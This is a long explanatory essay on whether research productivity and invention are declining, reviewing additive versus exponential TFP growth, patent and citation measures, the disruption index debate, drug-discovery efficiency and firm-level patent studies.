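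The choice of equation greatly affects long forecasts. Philippon estimates that with a constant population, American GDP in 2060 would be about twice its 2020 level under exponential growth and 1.59 times under additive growth. The range for the exponential forecast, 1.6 to 2.6, is about three times as wide as the additive range of 1.42 to 1.76. Additive growth also implies lower interest rates in the long run. Future generations would be less rich than economists usually assume, which strengthens the case for spending on climate change now. Additive growth weakens the case for subsidising research, because a discovery today would not make later discoveries easier.

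Philippon supports this view with a thought experiment. If the United States had switched to electricity twenty years earlier, GDP today would be twice as high under exponential growth, which he finds wildly implausible, and about 15% higher under additive growth. This is a good argument against Romer's model, in which a head start lasts forever in percentage terms, but a much weaker one against Charles Jones's, in which a head start fades.

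### Straight in which units?

Because TFP is a residual, its path depends on how economists measure labour and capital. Philippon measured it in several ways for American business since 1947. The yearly gain is flat if better education counts as part of TFP, but declines slightly if education counts as an improvement in labour, though the decline is not statistically significant.

Economists can also measure technology by how much it multiplies labour alone, rather than labour and capital together. If capital's share is a third, this labour-only measure equals ordinary TFP to the power 1.5, so if one is a straight line, the other must be a curve. The labour-only measure drifts upwards when education is counted as technology, though again not significantly, and is flat when education is left out.

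Exponential growth does not have this problem, because an exponential raised to any power is still an exponential. The percentage growth rate also falls in every version, so the evidence that growth slowed in percentage terms is much stronger than the evidence that the yearly gain was constant. In the idea production function with fixed research effort, a β of 1 for ordinary TFP becomes 0.67 for the other measure, and neither number is more correct.

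Americans can't repeat the twentieth century's expansion of schooling or its opening of skilled jobs to women and Black Americans. Philippon accepts that his estimate of b may be too high if these changes produced large one-time gains.

### Additive growth or a slowing exponential?

Lukas Finnveden, in the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* (2022), recommended and summarised a critique of Philippon's statistics. By his account, exponential curves fit longer periods better in a fair comparison, and the straight line does better on recent data mainly because of the assumptions about random errors.

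Philippon's additive model assumes yearly shocks of a constant absolute size, while the exponential model of Jones and colleagues assumes shocks of a constant percentage size. American TFP fits the first pattern better. In absolute terms, its yearly fluctuations were about as large after the Second World War as before it, but in percentage terms they were much smaller. This better fit will raise the additive model's score on a test of whole probability distributions, even if its central forecast is no better.

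Jones and colleagues have since compared only the central forecasts. With TFP set to 1 in 1890, the typical ten-year error was 0.26 for the additive model and 0.40 for the exponential model. The additive model's advantage therefore does not come only from the assumed shocks. But the comparison does not address the point about longer periods, for which Philippon himself needs breaks in the trend.

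The American data also do not rule out curves between a straight line and an exponential. Suppose TFP rose from 1 to 2.8 between 1947 and 2019. In the middle of the period, an exponential with those endpoints runs up to 12% below the straight line, while an algebraic path with β = 0.5 runs at most about 6% below it. That 6% gap is not much more than the typical error of Philippon's ten-year forecasts, so 72 years of data can count against a constant exponential without showing that the path is exactly straight.

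I think the evidence supports using a straight line to forecast technology a few decades ahead, but not treating it as a law of technology. A growth rate that keeps falling would produce nearly the same data. Philippon argues that anyone who keeps lowering the exponential growth rate to match events is in effect using the additive model. That is a fair criticism of the forecasts, but a growth rate could also fall for a specific reason and then recover.

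### The decline in research productivity

Bloom and colleagues found a 41-fold fall in research productivity, which they measured using percentage growth. Additive growth explains only a small part of that fall. Research effort rose 23-fold, so if the yearly gain was constant, the gain per researcher fell 23-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 84% of the 41-fold fall.

The fall in research productivity is about 13-fold on Bloom and colleagues' figures for total factor productivity, which show the yearly gain rising. Philippon and his co-authors acknowledge that the additive model does not solve the puzzle of this fall.

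Philippon nevertheless reads his results as evidence that past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones, which means β = 1. But if β = 1, λ = 1 and effort rose 23-fold, the yearly gain should also have risen 23-fold. For the gain to stay constant while TFP roughly tripled, β would have to be about 3.7.

Philippon could keep β = 1 by supposing that extra researchers add almost nothing, or that research effort only appears to have risen because early records miss so much of it. But for missing records to explain the whole puzzle, unrecorded work in the 1930s would have to have been more than twenty times as large as recorded research. He also mentions Young's proposal that a larger population spreads its research over more products.

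These explanations have very different implications if the number of researchers stops growing. If β is 1, the yearly gain stays constant and TFP keeps rising in a straight line. If β is 3.7, each further doubling of TFP cuts the yearly gain to less than a sixth of its previous size.

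## Whether inventions can be counted and weighed

Productivity figures can't show whether growth per researcher fell because important inventions became rarer or because each one adds less than it used to. Separating the two requires counting inventions and judging their importance. Huebner did this with one chronology. Other researchers have used encyclopaedias, patent classifications, the wording of patents, citations and surveys of scientists.

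### Expert lists

Charles Murray, an American political scientist, compiled separate inventories of achievements in eight scientific and technical fields between 800 BCE and 1950 for his 2003 book *Human Accomplishment*, as he describes in *Does America Still Have What It Takes?* (Murray 2014). He scored people by how much attention reference works gave them compared with others in the same field. The essayist Gwern notes in *Scientific stagnation* that the sciences were most productive per person in the late 1800s. That is close to Huebner's peak of 1873.

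Murray tried to limit the bias towards recent work, which Modis also described, by stopping at 1950 and using only reference works written after that date. According to passages from his book quoted on the blog broncobilli (2016), he thought the remaining error might favour earlier work, because later discoveries were more complex and a list may undercount them. Radio, for example, depended on many separate advances but could appear as a single entry.

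The lists match fairly well. The Adam Smith Institute reports that the psychologist Michael Woodley found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's series and Murray's, and of 0.853 between Huebner's and an index based on Isaac Asimov's chronology of science. A correlation of 1 would mean that two series moved exactly together.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The limited space that may have biased Huebner's list could affect the others too. If two historians each listed 20 events per decade, their counts per person would correlate perfectly, even though neither list measured the rate of invention. Historians also read each other's books, so their lists are not independent.

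Woodley (2012), in *The social and scientific temporal correlates of genotypic intelligence*, argued that changes in inherited intelligence drive the rate of innovation. But any two series that each drift in one direction for long enough will correlate strongly, whatever the cause, so a correlation between the two is poor evidence for his explanation.

Combining different kinds of counts creates another problem. *Inventive processes in nature* charts innovations per billion people over history. The first seven points come from a timeline of inventions, while the last two come from patent counts, on the assumption that 2% of patents are put to any real use. If the true share were 5%, the last two points would be two and a half times as high.

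### Patents per inventor and new combinations

Patents name their inventors, so researchers can count patents per inventor. Deborah Strumsky, José Lobo and Joseph Tainter reported in 2010 that this number had fallen in the United States since the 1970s, while teams had grown. Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University found much the same. In work that Gwern quotes, he cites a fall of about 50% in patents per American research worker after 1975 and says that teams grew roughly enough to account for it.

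If every inventor works on one patent a year and the average team grows from two people to three, patents per inventor fall from a half to a third. The fall could mean that an invention now takes more work, that each patent covers more, or that companies credit more of their staff. Dividing patents by all research workers includes many people who do basic science, which rarely leads to patents. Dividing by named inventors avoids this problem but leaves out everyone who tried to invent something and failed.

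In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues counted how often American patents from 1790 to 2010 introduced a new technology code and how often they introduced a new combination of codes. Patent examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new. One of the roughly 161,000 codes, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing.

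Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations grew exponentially at similar rates. New codes then became much rarer, but new combinations did not. About 60% of patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had used, and this share stayed roughly constant for two centuries. Patents with only one code fell from nearly half of the total in the nineteenth century to about 12%.

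Inventors are unlikely to run out of combinations. With 150,000 codes, roughly the number in use by the late nineteenth century, there are about 11 billion possible pairs and more than 500 trillion possible sets of three. But most of these would be useless, like the espresso-making toothbrush that Youn and colleagues give as an example. A constant share of new combinations therefore doesn't show that they are as valuable as before.

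There is some evidence that inventors have become less adventurous. Youn and colleagues call a patent narrow if all its codes come from the same broad class of technology. Among patents with several codes, about half were narrow before 1930 and about 30% in the decades after the Second World War. The share began to rise around 1970 and returned to about half.

The slowdown in new codes is harder to interpret. When examiners create a code, they also apply it to every older patent that used the same technology. The code then dates from the oldest of those patents, which may be a crude forerunner from a century earlier. The first patent examiners also had a large stock of existing technology to classify, so the early growth in codes partly reflects the start of the patent system.

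### Breakthroughs in the wording of patents

In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2020), Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues tried to identify important patents by analysing the text of patents. They assumed that an important patent differs from the patents before it and resembles the ones after it. Patent text is available for the whole period from 1840 to 2010, whereas the patent office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947.

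They first measured how similar each pair of patents is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A word counts for more if it makes up a larger share of a patent's text and if it was rare in patents that came before the older one in the pair. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which later became very common. Because the phrase was rare in 1888, later patents that use it count as strongly similar to Tesla's.

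A patent's importance score is its total similarity to patents from the next ten years divided by its total similarity to patents from the previous five. A patent with totals of 60 and 20 scores 3, while one that belongs to an established line of work might have totals of 60 and 60 and score 1. Elias Howe's 1846 sewing-machine patent had no close predecessors and sixteen close successors within five years.

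Kelly and colleagues tested the scores on about 250 historically significant patents. On average, these ranked above 74% of all patents by score, compared with 54% by citations. Most of that advantage came from comparisons between periods, because after subtracting each year's average, the figures were 78% by score and 75% by citations. The scores also included some large errors, with pasteurisation and Morse code ranked in the bottom fifth.

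To build a historical series, the researchers subtracted each year's average score from that year's patent scores, classed the top 10% of all patents as breakthroughs, and divided the yearly number of breakthroughs by the US population. The series has three high periods: 1870–1880, 1920–1935, and 1985 to the end of the data. Poets&Quants (2019), a news site about business schools, reports that the researchers share Gordon's view that productivity growth has slowed but consider the latest wave comparable to the earlier ones.

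If they are right, invention per person has no single peak in the nineteenth century. If the rate per person was the same in 1880 and 2000, there would have been more than five times as many breakthroughs in 2000, because the population had grown more than fivefold.

But the series can't detect a general decline in the quality of patents. If every patent in 1990 were half as important as its counterpart in 1890, subtracting the yearly averages would remove the difference. Kelly and colleagues have a good reason to subtract them, since language and the number of patents also change over time.

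The adjustment may also exaggerate the latest wave. Suppose three patents score 2, 3 and 4. If twice as many patents follow them, their scores become 4, 6 and 8. Subtracting each set's average leaves −1, 0 and 1 for the first set and −2, 0 and 2 for the second. More patents can therefore pass a fixed threshold just because patenting is growing quickly, as it was after 1980. The count is also divided by the American population alone, though it doesn't seem to exclude foreign inventors. They received about 9% of American patents in 1916 and now receive more than half.

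When the series rose by one standard deviation, a typical fluctuation, productivity tended to grow 0.5 to 2 percentage points a year faster over the next decade. The latest wave fits this pattern poorly, since Gordon's estimates show fast growth only between 1994 and 2004.

### The disruption index

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in the journal *Nature* that papers and patents were becoming less disruptive. They used an index of whether later work cites a paper instead of the research it built on, or together with it. The formula is

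disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. Park and colleagues counted citations over five years. The index ranges from 1, for work that replaces what came before, to −1, for work that consolidates it.

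Suppose a new paper has two references. Over the next five years, six papers cite only the new paper, two cite it along with one of its references, and two cite only the references. The index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. The table shows how the index changes with the new paper's reference list when the number of later papers citing the new paper stays at eight.

| Reference list | F | B | R | Disruption |
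|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two references | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Many references, some of them famous | 5 | 3 | 92 | 0.02 |
| Missing from the database | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Park and colleagues analysed about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The average disruption index for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, and the average for patents also fell steeply from 1980. Skeptic's *The Waning of Scientific Innovation* described this as a drop in innovation of at least 90%. That is a misreading, because the average can fall when the number of disruptive papers stays the same and the number of ordinary ones rises.

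In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued that the decline came mainly from records like the one in the last row of the table. A bug in the plotting software had removed every record with a score of exactly 1 from Park and colleagues' charts of the distribution, but not from their averages. The bug removed 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents. In the databases where Holst and colleagues could check, 97% of these papers and 78% of these patents had no recorded references.

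Holst and colleagues looked up a random sample of the original documents and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents recorded as having no references did contain them. Such records became less common as databases improved. If 20% of records wrongly score 1 for disruption and the rest average 0.01, the overall average is about 0.21. If the share of errors then drops to 2%, the average falls to 0.03, a decline of 86%, although the papers are no less disruptive.

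Removing the records that scored 1 almost eliminated the decline for papers and made it much smaller for patents. Holst and colleagues also examined a test in which Park and colleagues had shuffled the citations at random but kept the number of references in each record. The average still fell almost exactly as it had in the real data, even though random citations contain no information about disruption.

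*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 reply by Park and colleagues, which reports a statistically significant decline even with the critics' own data and regression. The decline was as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel prizewinner's. This could mean that the decline is large, or that the index barely distinguishes Nobel-winning work from ordinary work. The reply makes it harder to claim that the whole decline was an error, but it doesn't show that the decline was as large as first reported.

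*Dimensions* (2023) also found missing references, with 13 million records in one large database listing none. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025) excludes such records and interprets the index more narrowly, as showing whether a paper has displaced its most cited reference. A laboratory method that everyone adopts could score low if people keep citing the earlier work too. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) adds that several versions of the index are equally defensible and may give different results.

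Wu and colleagues, who include Park, Leahey and Funk, list 105 studies of trends in disruption, a large majority of which report a decline. The studies are far from independent, since twenty used one database, Microsoft Academic Graph, and seven more used another derived from it. One of the exceptions, which covers 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, found that the trend was no larger than noise after statistical controls. Wu and colleagues object that this study started after the steepest decline and excluded papers with fewer than ten references.

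Some of the studies don't use citations, which makes them more useful as a check. Bowen and colleagues analysed the text of American patents and found that average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Studies that measured similarities between products also found declines for cars and mobile phones. But the car data begin in 2014, so the earliest models have few recorded predecessors and may look original for the same reason as a paper with no references.

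Bowen's result may be compatible with the wave of breakthroughs that Kelly and colleagues found after 1985, although the two seem to conflict. Bowen measured the average patent, while Kelly and colleagues counted the best ones. A large increase in minor patents lowers the average without removing any breakthroughs.

Li and colleagues found that the share of scientific papers with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the yearly number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. World population more than doubled over that period, so the number of highly disruptive papers per person fell by more than half.

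The trend also varies by field. One study that Wu and colleagues list found that disruption rose in AI research after 2014, but another found that it fell in AI patents over the past two decades. Highly disruptive patents in general became more common again after 2008, especially in information technology.

### Scientists' own rankings

In 2018, Patrick Collison, a technology entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist, showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* gives the example of choosing between the Compton effect, which won in 1927, and giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007. Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often scientists chose a discovery from one decade over a discovery from another.

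Physicists preferred the discoveries of the 1910s through the 1930s, when quantum mechanics developed, and ranked later decades lower. *Science is getting harder* reports that in chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century rated higher than those from the first. According to ArtsJournal's *We’re Spending More On Scientific Research But Are We Getting Less*, Collison and Nielsen concluded that science was producing its most important breakthroughs at a nearly constant rate, while the number of scientists and their budgets had grown enormously.

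The survey avoids the problem of minor papers because it compares only outstanding work. But physicists learn early quantum mechanics from textbooks, so they may recognise its importance more easily. Older discoveries have also had more time to prove useful. Both effects favour the past, the opposite of the bias that Murray worried about.

The rankings also stop at the 1980s, because the Nobel committees had made too few awards for later work. In physics, only three discoveries made since 1990 had won by 2018, according to passages quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). Clancy reports that about 90% of awards went to work less than twenty years old before the 1970s, but only about half did by 2015. Collison and Nielsen took the delay as a sign of decline. It could equally mean that more good discoveries are waiting for a prize, since the number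 of prizes hardly changes from year to year.

### Totals, rates and averages

In *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, Cowen and Ben Southwood distinguish progress per person from total progress. Sorting the measures this way reduces most of the disagreement between them.

| Measure | Yearly total | Relative to people or to all inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Huebner's list, 1873–2000 | Up by about 60% | Down 63% per head |
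| Index based on Asimov, over about a century | Down by about 20% | Down fivefold per head |
| New technology codes since 1870 | Much slower growth | Far fewer per patent |
| New combinations of codes | Rising with patents | Steady at 60% of patents |
| Breakthrough patents, 1880–2000 | Up more than fivefold | Roughly equal per head |
| Highly disruptive papers, 1965–2020 | Steady | Down by more than half per head |

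The Asimov index total combines the fivefold fall per head with a nearly fourfold rise in population. In the row for breakthrough patents, the first and latest waves count as equally high per head.

There is little evidence here of a large fall in the total number of important inventions. The evidence for a fall per person is stronger, but it comes mostly from expert lists and citations. The lists have limited space, the citation data have serious errors, and the best long series of patents suggests a rise per person in the United States. The most consistent finding is that the average paper or patent has become less original, but average originality matters less for growth than the number and value of the best papers and patents.

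None of these measures shows how much an invention raises productivity. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) describe five common measures of research productivity and point out that they don't move together. For example, publications per researcher have risen sharply, while novelty and disruption have not.

A better measure would weight each invention by how much money it saves. If an invention halves the cost of something that makes up 2% of spending, it raises what people can afford by about 1%. Adding up these gains would show whether growth now depends on fewer important inventions or on smaller ones. The count would have to include unpatented inventions and small improvements, without fixing the number of entries per period. The total would also have to be divided by the number of people who could have contributed,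 including those who tried and failed.

Judges would have to assess each invention the same number of years after it appeared, so that older ones had no advantage. Electric motors took about forty years to transform factories. With a forty-year delay, a measure compiled in 2026 could cover inventions only up to 1986, which would leave out the World Wide Web.

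## Why more research has not brought faster growth

Research raises growth only if laboratories hire capable people, those people find something new, and companies use it widely enough to raise output. American research effort has grown far faster than output, so at least one of these steps must yield less than it used to, but national totals can't show which one.

*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, a blog post, compares the economy to a car that burns more fuel every year without accelerating faster. The engine may need repairs, or the car may be going uphill. Bloom and colleagues attribute the whole gap between research effort and growth to β, the parameter for how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. The post argues that many other combinations of parameters fit their figures equally well.

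Let I be the stock of ideas, as distinct from total factor productivity (TFP), and suppose that 1% more ideas raises TFP by σ%. Let b measure how much harder it gets to raise I by a given percentage as I grows. If research effort grows by 4.3% a year, the stock of ideas eventually grows by λ × 4.3% / b a year, and TFP grows σ times as fast.

| Case | λ | b | σ | Growth of ideas | Growth of TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
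| Ideas get much harder to find | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Ideas do less for output | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Researchers duplicate each other's work | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |

TFP grows equally fast in every case, but the number of ideas grows three times as fast in one of them. Counting ideas could therefore help tell the explanations apart.

Some evidence supports the duplication explanation. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, cites two studies that pooled many independent estimates and found that returns diminished only weakly as the stock of ideas grew, but fairly strongly as research inputs grew. The estimates are hard to compare, though, because some researchers measure ideas by patents and others by total factor productivity.

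### Discovery gets harder

Kortum's 1997 paper *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, which is mainly about patenting, models research as a search in which an idea is useful only if it beats the best one so far. If researchers have already tried K ideas for a product, the next one has about a 1 in K chance of being the best. Suppose the number of ideas tried grows by 4% a year. Researchers then try 0.04 × K new ideas in a year, and on average 0.04 of them beat the previous best, however large K is. An economy with 1,000 products would average 40 patentable improvements a year, even as its research workforce kept growing.

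At β = 3, a new record is on average about a third better than the old one on a logarithmic scale, so 0.04 records a year give growth of about 1.3%. Kortum built his model to explain why the number of patents had stayed roughly constant for forty years while research employment rose sharply and productivity kept growing, and it does this well. But patenting began rising quickly in the years before his paper appeared and kept rising afterwards, which the model does not predict unless patents became easier to get.

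Charles Jones's combinatorial model, in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), allows the number of patents to rise. He assumes that excellent ideas are much rarer than in Kortum's model, so the quality of the best of K recipes is proportional only to the logarithm of K. But N ingredients make 2^N recipes, and the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N, so the quality of the best recipe is proportional to the number of ingredients. Ten ingredients make about a thousand recipes and twenty make about a million, but the best of the million is only about twice as good as the best of the thousand. Quality grows exponentially only if the number of ingredients does, and that requires a growing number of researchers.

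In the model, each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes and yields about 0.7 new records on average. If every researcher adds the same number of ingredients a year, records per researcher stay constant. Each record raises quality by about the same absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Patents per researcher can therefore hold steady while percentage growth gets harder. However, the model assumes that people have evaluated every recipe their ingredients allow, and fifty ingredients already allow more than a million billion.

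Benjamin Jones gives a different reason why discovery gets harder in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009). Inventors must learn what others have discovered before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, they can either study for longer or specialise more narrowly and rely on teams, but both choices reduce how much each person invents.

He tested this on American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, the average team grew by about 17% per decade, and the chance that an inventor would switch to another field fell by about 6% per decade. Teams were also larger and inventors more specialised in fields with more to learn, as his theory predicts. Cheaper communication could explain why teams grew, but it does not so easily explain why they were larger in those fields.

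If these trends ran for forty years, teams would grow by 87%. If each team still invented as much as before, inventions per person would fall by 47%. Inventors would also start 2.4 years later, shortening a thirty-year career by 8%. Together, these changes would halve each person's output, but research productivity in the whole economy fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, add that Jones connects age and team size to economic growth only through his model, not in the data.

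### Drug discovery

Drug development is an extreme case of falling research productivity. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and three co-authors reported that the number of new drugs American regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of around 80-fold. They called this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

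"Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency" suggests four causes. The first is the "better than the Beatles" problem: a new drug has to compete with all the successful old ones, many of which are now cheap generics. If an existing pill already cures 90% of patients, a new one can help only the other 10%. Kortum's model has the same mechanism. The second cause is that regulators became more cautious after each safety scandal and rarely relaxed the rules afterwards. Third, companies tended to add staff and money without enough regard for results. Fourth, they relied too heavily on screening huge numbers of molecules against single targets, which looked efficient in the laboratory but did not produce more successful drugs.

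Only competition from old drugs clearly means that discovery has become harder. Stricter rules raise the cost of proving that a drug works, and wasteful spending makes research look less productive than it could be.

The decline has since stopped. The US Food and Drug Administration's main drug centre approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), which Scannell co-wrote, reported that approvals per dollar had started rising around 2010. The likely reasons include better genetic evidence about which molecules to target and a shift towards rare diseases, where a new drug has few existing treatments to improve on. But spending also rose, so approvals per dollar recovered much less than approvals did and remained far below their 1950s level.

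Drug companies may also have compensated for the shortage of new chemistry. Fort and colleagues cite Teng (2025), who found that researchers now discover new functional groups of molecules less often, but that new drugs combining such groups make up for the decline. American patents show the same pattern. New technology codes are becoming rarer, but new combinations of codes remain common.

### Patents rise, but growth does not

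Fort and colleagues tested whether discovery has become harder by examining separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. They matched patents to Census Bureau records on private American employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. Because the patent office takes years to grant a patent, their main results cover applications up to 2016.

Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose by about half among all the firms in the government's research surveys. Among companies listed on the stock market, which many earlier studies relied on, they ended slightly below their starting level. Listed companies' share of patents also fell, from 63% to 55%, and manufacturers' share fell from more than 70% to 30%. Earlier researchers who looked only at listed companies or manufacturers therefore missed much of the increase.

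The increase does not seem to consist only of trivial patents. Citations from other firms per research dollar rose, then levelled off in the last decade of the data. Breakthrough patents, those whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, surged with personal computers and the Internet around 1990, then fell steeply. Breakthroughs per research dollar still ended higher than they began.

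Fort and colleagues also measured what happened when the same firm did more research. In 1977–1981, a firm with 10% more accumulated research spending obtained about 2.5% more patents. By 2012–2016, it obtained almost 5% more. The response of citations and breakthroughs also held steady or rose for every measure of research, except that the response of citations to the payroll of research laboratories fell by a small, statistically insignificant amount. A promising year could lead a firm both to spend more and to patent more, so these results don't prove that the extra research caused the extra patents. But this bias would have to grow over time to produce the upward trend.

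Fort and colleagues also tested whether firms obtained fewer patents over time for reasons unrelated to their own research. They found a steady, statistically significant decline in only two of 18 versions of the test. One of those two was the most conventional, which compares patents with research spending, and they accept that its result somewhat supports the idea that patents are getting harder to obtain.

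The count of two in 18 is also less informative than it looks. Each estimate is an intercept, the number of patents that the equation predicts for a firm with one unit of research. Because the response to research changes over time, the trend in the intercept depends on the size of that unit. Measuring research spending in millions of dollars instead of dollars would change the trend by a factor of about 21 over the whole period.

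Patents also remained connected to growth. A firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster than another's had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. The growth that patents did not explain did fall, after rising until the early 1990s, and ended close to where it had started.

Fort and colleagues also break down the growth in patenting firms' total sales. The table adds up their five-year figures, which don't sum exactly because of rounding.

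| Contribution to sales growth, in percentage points | 1977–1997 | 1997–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in patents | 8 | 11 |
| Growth in employment | 21 | 6 |
| Everything else | 18 | 8 |
| Total | 45 | 25 |

Patents contributed slightly more to sales growth in the second period, while total sales growth fell by almost half. Most of that fall came from slower hiring, which is not a failure of technology. The contribution of "everything else" also looks too large in the first period, because the census began to cover finance, insurance and real estate in 1992, which made sales appear to jump.

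### What the patent results can and cannot rule out

The answer to "Are ideas getting harder to find?" depends on whether we measure the number of new ideas per researcher or the percentage growth each researcher adds to the stock of ideas. Suppose 100 researchers produce 100 patents a year, adding 5% to an existing stock of 2,000. Later, 300 researchers produce 450 patents a year, adding 5% to a stock of 9,000. Patents per researcher have risen by half, but percentage growth per researcher has fallen by two-thirds.

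These numbers are close to what happened. Research spending in the census data nearly tripled, and patents per research dollar rose by half. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more research can raise the number of patents without raising how fast the total stock of patents grows. In Charles Jones's recipe model, patents per researcher hold steady and growth in the patent stock translates into productivity growth at a constant rate, but lasting growth still requires the number of researchers to keep rising. The patent results therefore count against Kortum's model much more than against Jones's.

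Fort and colleagues partly answer this by reporting that growth in the national patent stock sped up over the period they studied, whereas the example assumes a constant rate. If the link from patents to productivity held steady, productivity growth should have risen too, so something else must have held it back.

That conclusion depends on a patent representing as much new knowledge in 2016 as in 1977. Courts allowed many more software and business-method patents during those years, and companies may have begun to patent inventions they would once have kept secret. Fort and colleagues also accept that unpatented ideas could be more important for growth and increasingly hard to find.

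*Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that patents must be a poor measure of innovation because patenting rose steeply and productivity growth did not. But this assumes that productivity growth is a good measure of innovation, which Fort and colleagues dispute. The article also cites Anne Marie Knott's finding that company revenue per dollar of research fell by 65% in thirty years. Revenue depends on prices, competition and hiring as well as ideas, so her finding is consistent with nearly every proposed explanation.

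A steady link within firms does not guarantee a steady benefit to the economy either. If a patent raises one company's sales by $10 million and cuts its rivals' sales by $8 million, the effect looks strong in that company's own records, but total sales rise by only $2 million. Leonid Kogan and his co-authors found that a firm's productivity rises with the value of its own patents and falls with the value of its competitors' patents.

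### What investors think patents are worth

*Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, estimates a patent's value from the unusual movement in the company's share price when the patent office grants the patent. Patents that are more valuable by this measure also tend to receive more citations.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the census study, used these values and got a much less encouraging result. In 1977–1981, a firm with 10% more accumulated research spending received patents worth about 2.7% more in total. By 2012–2016, a firm with more accumulated spending received patents worth no more in total, and the relationship between research laboratory payroll and total patent value had turned negative. The main text of the 2026 version leaves out the measure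 of patent value.

Fort and colleagues found that, after allowing for firms' research, the value of their patents rose over time, but the additional value that came with additional research disappeared. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes this result, not quite accurately, as a fall in the market value of the average patent.

The loss of value could mean that firms spend extra research money on minor inventions, although the results for citations and breakthroughs suggest otherwise. It could also mean that companies' new products increasingly take sales from their own older ones. The share price also reflects only what the owner can earn, which may be little from a discovery that helps a whole industry and a lot from an otherwise useless invention that blocks a competitor.

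### Markets that reward better firms less

National productivity is an average across firms, weighted by their size, so it can grow slowly even when every firm improves. If one company produces $100 an hour per worker and another produces $200, and the more productive one employs 60% of the workers, the average is $160. If both companies then improve by 10% but the more productive one's share of workers drops to 50%, the average rises only about 3%, to $165.

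Something like this may have happened in the United States. According to Asterisk, Ryan Decker and his co-authors found that the average firm's productivity kept growing at its earlier rate while less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020), by the same economists, examined how firms respond when their productivity changes. Productivity differences between firms had widened, which should have moved more workers to the most productive ones. But productive firms expanded less in response than before, so fewer workers moved.

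In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2023), Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates tried to identify the cause of the decline. In their model, a leader and a follower compete in each industry, and the follower sometimes catches up. They compared the effects of taxes, research subsidies, entry costs and the rate of catching up, and found that followers catching up more slowly explained most of the decline. When followers rarely catch up, leaders have less reason to keep improving and new firms have less reason to enter.

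Akcigit and Ates interpret this as a sign that knowledge is spreading more slowly from leaders to followers. The *Asterisk* essay objects that the model measures only how often followers catch up, which could also depend on regulation, finance or the leaders' market power. Fort and colleagues also suggest that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas, but they did not measure this directly.

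Weaker competition is a plausible reason for slow growth since about 2000, but it can't explain most of the long decline in research productivity, which fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Productivity had already fallen about fivefold by the 1960s, well before competition weakened in American markets. Weaker competition alone could explain the whole decline only if it had cancelled out almost all the benefit of a 23-fold rise in research.

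Computer chips are also hard to explain this way. The number of transistors on the most advanced chips measures what engineers can make, and engineers needed 18 times as much research to keep that number growing at the same rate. Crop yields, by contrast, may stagnate because farmers are slow to buy better seed, even when breeders are doing well.

### Different researchers and defensive research

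The average ability of researchers may also have fallen. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that the best researchers enter the field first and less talented people join as it expands. Average output per researcher then falls even if ideas are as easy to find as ever. From data on researchers' earnings and their share of the workforce, they conclude that average ability has fallen substantially and that this explains a large part of the decline in research productivity.

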